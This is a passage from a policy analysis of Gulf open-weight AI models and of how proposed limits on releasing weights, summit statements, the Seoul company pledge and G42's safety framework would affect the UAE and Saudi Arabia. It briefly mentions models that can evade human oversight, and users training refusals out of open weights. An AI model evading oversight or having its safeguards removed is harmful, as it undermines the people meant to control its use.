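| Apex-Agents (long professional tasks, %) | 24.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| MCPMark (using tools, %) | 67.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 66.9 | 65.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, %) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy, %) | 23.0 | 24.0 | 17.0 | 43.0 | 40.0 |

Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and on the standard scale a 143-point gap means judges would prefer Claude Sonnet 5's work to K2 Horizon's about seven times in ten. K2 Horizon does as well as the closed models at using tools but has far less factual knowledge.

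The distance from the frontier is greater than the table suggests, because the card leaves out Fable 5, as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which HUMAIN chose for its own comparison. HUMAIN has published only Arabic scores for humain-m3, so the best indication of its general ability is MiniMax-M3's results. These suggest that humain-m3 is roughly level with K2 Horizon, better at science and worse at using tools. Falcon's current models are much smaller and belong further back.

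Another kind of rule would forbid the release of any model with a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon. The Fable 5 case was similar, since a demonstration of cyberattack skills prompted the order. It is harder to tell whether this kind of rule would cover the Gulf models. The safety results that MBZUAI published for K2 Think V2 mainly measured how often the model refused harmful requests. For open weights, it matters more how much the model could help someone who had removed the refusals.

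Whether a rule covered Gulf models would also depend on where regulators set the threshold. If Anthropic was right that many capable models could have found the weakness that worried the government, a strict standard might cover K2 Horizon and the stronger Chinese models. If the government was right that Fable 5 posed an unusual danger, K2 Horizon is probably too weak to raise the same concern.

### If China and the United States stopped publishing

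A release threshold could affect Gulf developers even if their governments never accepted it. Suppose China and the United States alone agreed not to publish the weights of new models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. HUMAIN would keep its copy of MiniMax-M3 but could not download the next version. It would have to train its own base model, pay for private access to another developer's weights, or let its products fall behind.

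TII and MBZUAI would be less exposed because they train base models themselves. The team behind Jais 3 could also continue its work because the model started from K2 Horizon. MBZUAI would have been as exposed as HUMAIN if it had kept building on Alibaba's Qwen, as it did for the first K2 Think.

HUMAIN's main obstacle would be a lack of expertise. By the earlier estimate, its planned chips could repeat a training run of 15 trillion tokens for a model like MiniMax-M3 in about a day and a half. Failed runs and experiments would multiply that time many times, but HUMAIN would still have enough computing capacity. It would find it harder to replace the researchers, cleaned data and tested methods that a developer like MiniMax has built up over years, although it could borrow some of the methods from K2 Horizon's published code and logs.

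An agreement between the United States and China would also change how much risk a Gulf release adds. K2 Horizon adds little risk today because people can already download stronger Chinese models. If those models stopped improving, MBZUAI could be publishing the strongest new open-weight model within one or two model generations. The United States and China would then have good reason to want the UAE in the agreement, and the United States could use the UAE's need for chips to press it to join.

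## Why the two governments publish weights, and what they have said about limits

Emirati officials and developers cite standing, talent, wider access to AI and less dependence on foreign suppliers as reasons for publishing models. Some of these are reasons to build a model but not to publish it. There is little sign so far that other governments build on Gulf models. Both Gulf states have endorsed international statements on AI safety that leave them free to publish weights. The closest either country has come to accepting a limit is a voluntary pledge that TII and G42 made in Seoul in May 2024.

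### Standing and talent

Abu Dhabi's research bodies have been frank about wanting recognition. When TII dropped the royalty on Falcon 40B in 2023, it said that free access would strengthen "the UAE's position as a global AI leader". MBZUAI called K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in AI history. Its president, Eric Xing, described the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it".

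Open release serves this aim well, because anyone can test a published model and a small state can top a public ranking without OpenAI's budget or customers. But rankings soon go out of date, and they don't show how many people use a model. In January 2026, Aletihad's report on Falcon-H1R still cited the number-one rankings of the first four Falcon generations "in their respective categories".

Downloads and derived models are better evidence of use, although automated systems can download the same file many times. Chinese developers are far ahead on downloads. Liu cites a Bloomberg report from August 2026 that Alibaba's open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, more than those of Meta or Google's parent company. Jais 3 is built on K2 Horizon, which shows that K2 Horizon works as a base for other models, but the same institute made both, so Jais 3 is weak evidence of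 outside demand.

Publishing can also help with recruitment, since researchers build careers on work that others can read and test. MBZUAI says its institute's foreign offices let it draw on talent from other AI centres while keeping frontier development in the UAE. The offices suggest that some of the people it wants would rather not move to Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI did not say in its announcement how many staff work in each city, which would help to show how much expertise is building up in the UAE.

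### Arabic and independence

Like the Gulf states, many governments want their own AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. Governments started 41 of these in the first half of 2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists economic growth, local language and culture, and autonomy among governments' motives, and notes that these often overlap.

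Most of the projects build data centres or provide access to computing power. Among those that develop models, about 40% now train from scratch. CNAS attributes the growth of this group to fear of losing access to foreign providers. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. The UAE's K2 series is unusually ambitious by comparison.

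A weaker model can still be worth having. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the result was better than Meta's Llama Scout. Foreign law is another reason for a government to run a model on its own servers. Chatham House, a British research institute, points out that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. An Emirati ministry can avoid this risk by running Falcon on its own servers, but not by running it on Amazon's.

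These are good reasons for a government to have its own copy of a model's weights, but they don't explain why it would publish them. HUMAIN is just as independent when it uses ALLaM 34B, which it keeps private, as MBZUAI is when it uses K2 Horizon. Publishing does bring the developer some practical benefits, such as free testing and improvements by outsiders.

The language argument for publishing weights is similar. A state can serve its own citizens with a closed Arabic model, as HUMAIN does through its chat application. Publishing the weights also lets a university in Morocco or a start-up in Jordan adapt the model to its own dialect, so most of the extra benefit goes to people outside the Gulf.

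Another test of whether the models meet a real need is whether the Gulf governments use them. MBZUAI is training 80,000 Emirati federal employees to work with AI agents, but it has not said that they will use K2. In Saudi Arabia, Aramco's digital arm chose China's DeepSeek for some of its industrial work, although ALLaM was available.

### Influence in poorer countries

Emirati officials usually explain their releases in terms of access rather than influence, as TII did when it dropped the Falcon 40B royalty. But a country that supplies the base model for another country's public services can expect some goodwill and perhaps later sales of computing power. Chen Jing, the Chinese commentator who praised the humain-m3 deal, made this case for China, arguing that open models let latecomers build sovereign AI at a manageable cost.

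The CNAS index suggests that the UAE has made little progress here. Most model projects that disclose a base use a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of those bases are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, followed by France's Mistral and Google's Gemma. CNAS found projects built on Alibaba's Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE itself. It names no Gulf model among the bases that other governments use, though a few projects may use one.

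Egypt, the most populous Arab country, is the most telling case because it entered the index only in the latest update, when several Arabic models from the Gulf were already free to download. Jais or Falcon would have been an obvious choice on Arabic ability alone, but a government may care more about a model's general ability, or about how many local engineers already know how to use it.

This evidence stops in June 2026, before MBZUAI released K2 Horizon. The newer models are stronger than the old ones and have a simpler licence than Falcon's, so foreign governments now have more reason to use them. The index will need at least another year or so of data to show whether they do.

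### The Falcon Foundation

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) once planned to share control of its Falcon models with outsiders. On 13 February 2024 it launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to support open-source generative AI, and committed $300 million to fund projects (Technology Innovation Institute, 2024). TII said the foundation would involve developers, universities and companies in decisions about the models, provide computing resources for Falcon research, help industries adapt the models to their needs, and reduce dependence on outside vendors.

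Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* described Falcon as an attempt to create a worldwide standard, as the Linux Foundation had done for the Linux operating system. TII would have had to change a lot to follow that model. Many competing companies write and maintain Linux together, and they trust it partly because none of them controls it, whereas a government laboratory makes Falcon and decides what goes into it.

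Al Bannai repeated his commitment to the foundation at the launch of Falcon 2 in May 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *UAE bets big on digitisation and AI in transition from fossil fuel*. Falcon has nevertheless remained TII's product. The general licence of December 2024 lets TII revise the use policy with no role for a foundation or its members. Aletihad's report on Falcon-H1R, almost two years after the launch, does not mention the foundation. TII may still fund projects through it, as the $300 million pledge had no timetable. But the shared decision-making that TII described in 2024 is not visible in how it licenses Falcon.

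### Whether the releases are mainly publicity

A sceptic could read much of this record as publicity meant to help the UAE attract investment and impress its partners in Washington. The announcements are full of superlatives, and some were overstated or premature. MBZUAI claimed that K2 Think beat far larger models, based on test scores in which the ETH Zurich researchers then found flaws. It also announced K2 Horizon's training data before most of it was available. Foreign governments mostly build on models from countries other than the UAE, and the Falcon Foundation has had little visible effect on TII's later licences.

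The main reply is that MBZUAI could have gotten publicity much more cheaply by continuing to adapt Qwen and announcing good scores. Instead, it trained its own base models, and by November 2026 it had published hundreds of checkpoints and logs that record its failures. Very little of that material makes headlines, but other researchers can use it, as the ETH team did with K2 Think's training data.

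The desire for publicity therefore explains the wording and timing of the Emirati releases better than their content. The case that publicity is the motive is stronger for Saudi Arabia, because HUMAIN announced humain-m3 as a future open-weight model and drew attention for it before publishing any weights.

### The summit statements

Both Gulf governments have taken part in the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and their records on the main statements are the same.

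*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (November 2023) lists both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the UK government named both as endorsing it. The countries agreed to study the risks of frontier AI and to develop policies that reflect those risks, while accepting that their approaches might differ. The declaration does not mention open models or weights.

In May 2024, ministers from both countries joined the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models". An open-weight model is publicly available in the ordinary sense, so that role would cover an open-weight frontier model from Abu Dhabi.

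The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples of severe risk included models that can evade human oversight and models that help with chemical or biological weapons. Their criteria for judging risk included how well a model's safeguards resist attack. Open-weight models would do badly on that criterion, since users can train the safeguards away. But the ministers did not commit to restricting release.

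A smaller group of ten countries and the European Union endorsed a separate text on safety research, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Neither Gulf state was among them.

The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, emphasised access more. According to MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025), the closing statement supported solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries' frameworks". China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The wording favours open models and lets each country set its own rules for them, so a government could sign without accepting any limit on releasing weights.

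Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, as did the United States and China, according to the Embassy of India in Belgrade. NewKerala's *88 Nations Unite* (2026) reported a focus on open-source ecosystems. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", so it would not stop a government from publishing a model or require it to.

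Between 2023 and 2026, these statements shifted in emphasis from the dangers of frontier models to wider access to AI. Both Gulf states endorsed statements of each kind. Their signatures show that they want to take part in these discussions, but are poor evidence of how either government would respond to a proposed limit on releasing weights.

### The pledge that TII and G42 made in Seoul

The company commitments from the Seoul summit are more specific than anything the governments endorsed. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names TII and G42 among the 16 organisations that agreed to them. The text, which is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains several promises about frontier models:

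1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", with input from the home government where appropriate.
3. Explain how safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds.
4. If no safeguards can do this, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish a safety framework that covers all this before the Paris summit of February 2025.

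Publishing weights surely counts as deploying a model, although the signatories did not define deployment. It makes the fourth promise hardest to keep, because the company gives up control over users and safeguards. A company that took the pledge seriously would have to keep the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model private.

The pledge is voluntary, however, and does not cover any current Gulf model. It applies only to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and K2 Horizon's flagship trails several closed models as well as the best open ones. The companies promised strong security for "unreleased model weights", which implies that they expected to keep releasing others. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, evidently saw no conflict between the pledge and releasing weights, as her statement for the announcement described TII as "committed to open source its large language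 models".

The pledge also does not cover most of the Gulf's developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI risks, reports that four more companies had joined the original 16 by December 2025. The 20 included MiniMax, the Chinese company that developed the base model for HUMAIN's humain-m3, but not MBZUAI, HUMAIN or any other Saudi organisation.

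TII appears to have missed the deadline for a framework. METR's review counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit, and TII's was not among them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, also includes TII among the signatories that had yet to publish one, with MiniMax, Mistral and others. TII knew the size of its models when it signed and promised a framework, which weakens the argument it could make that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing to cover.

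### G42's framework and what it means for release

G42 published its framework in February 2025. It tracks two dangerous abilities. The first is helping with biological weapons, either by helping someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop one or by helping to design new ones that could do much more damage. The second is helping with cyberattacks. In its press release, G42 also mentioned risks from autonomous decisions, but its summary of the framework lists autonomy only as a possible later addition.

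The framework ties these abilities to four levels of security. In effect, any model above level 1 has to stay closed, although G42 does not express this as a ban on release. At level 1, a model has minimal hazardous abilities and G42 may release it openly. At level 2, G42 must make it "highly unlikely" that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could get the weights, which it could not do if it posted them on Hugging Face. Levels 3 and 4 require protection against state-supported theft attempts.

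Because this limit depends on a model's own capability, it is stricter in one respect than a rule that compares the model with its rivals. G42 would have to keep a level 2 model private even if a Chinese developer had already published a stronger one. In practice, G42 might not accept that disadvantage.

Much depends on how G42 decides which level a model belongs to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers praised G42's clearly defined security levels, dedicated governance board and plans for internal and external audits, but criticised its thresholds as imprecise and found too little commitment to share test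 results.

They also found that G42 had not shown its tests would bring out as much of a model's ability as a determined attacker could. This weakness matters especially for open models, because someone who downloads the weights can spend months training the model for a harmful purpose. If G42 tests a dangerous model less thoroughly than that, it could put the model at level 1 and publish it, with no way to correct the mistake.

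Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, a research group that helped G42 write the framework, and they disclose this. METR also helped. The scores also measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. G42 promised yearly external reviews and a transparency report, which would be better evidence if they included test results for particular models.

It is also unclear which models the framework covers. G42 released K2 Think jointly with MBZUAI seven months after publishing the framework, so it had reason to apply the framework's tests to that model. K2 Horizon came from MBZUAI's institute, which has not joined the Seoul pledge. The UAE's strongest open models may therefore come from a developer with no published rule about when to withhold weights.

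### How four outcomes would affect the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The comparison below is analysis, not a report of either government's stated preferences. It assumes that the UAE will keep training its own base models and that Saudi Arabia will keep adapting foreign ones.

| Outcome | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Can publish anything, in competition with stronger free models | Can adapt each new foreign base model |
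| US-led limit without China | Falls further behind Chinese developers if it joins | Gives up little as a publisher and can still use Chinese models |
| Global treaty | Stops publishing its largest models, but so do its rivals | Loses its supply of new base models |
| Limits on Chinese models only | Could attract users who need another open model | Has to replace the base of humain-m3 |

Saudi Arabia probably gains more than the UAE if there are no limits on releasing weights. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN can wait for other developers to pay for new open models and then add Arabic to them. The UAE's MBZUAI has to pay for each new generation of its models itself, and they get less attention if stronger models are free.

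The worst case for the UAE would be joining the United States and its partners in a limit that had a low threshold and left out China. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover K2 Horizon's flagship, while one of 10²⁶ would cover no Gulf model yet. Under the lower limit, Chinese developers could keep publishing stronger models after MBZUAI had to stop. Saudi Arabia would lose less because it publishes less, unless the agreement also restricted the use of foreign models.

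A global treaty would reverse their positions. MBZUAI would have to keep its largest models private, but Chinese and American developers would be under the same rule, so the UAE would keep its place relative to them. In return for favourable terms, it could also offer the system it has already proposed for verifying where chips are and who uses them. HUMAIN would have no new Chinese base model to download. The treaty would probably affect TII least because TII concentrates on small models.

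Limits on Chinese models alone would suit the UAE best. If Washington made chip licences conditional on a promise not to use Chinese models, Emirati projects that use Qwen would have to switch, but they could move to K2 Horizon. Other governments in the same position might choose it too. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN would have to repeat humain-m3's Arabic training on a new base model, and Aramco would have to replace DeepSeek.

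### Whether chip access could secure their consent

American control over chips would probably be enough to get the UAE to accept a limit that also bound China. The UAE would give up little by promising to withhold very powerful models while it has none, and Abu Dhabi already made a larger sacrifice for chips when G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and investments. Washington could apply pressure without a new law, since G42's exemption expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. TII and MBZUAI made no promises to BIS, but the government that founded them also wants G42 to get its chips.

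Saudi Arabia's consent would depend on what Washington asked for. HUMAIN could easily promise not to publish frontier weights, because it has none of its own. Promising to stop using Chinese models would be much harder, and HUMAIN would want chips or guaranteed access to American models in exchange.

The best argument against using chips this way is that it would confirm the fear that makes governments want open weights. Lawfare (2026) describes countries as hedging against the possibility that Washington will "restrict access, or use technology dependence as leverage". CNAS advises the United States to make access to its technology more predictable instead. A Gulf government might sign under pressure, then spend more on avoiding the next demand.

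This objection is stronger for models than for chips. The Gulf states can't easily leave Nvidia because they have no equally good source of advanced chips, but a ministry can switch from an American model to a Chinese one by downloading a file. If Washington got a Gulf government to promise not to publish weights, it might also make Chinese open weights more attractive to that government.

The United States would also have to accept the same limit it asked of others. Its only general export control on weights exempted published models. Nvidia, whose chips give Washington its leverage, leads an alliance that promotes open models and includes G42. Gulf officials could reasonably ask why Abu Dhabi should withhold a model that an American company would be free to publish.
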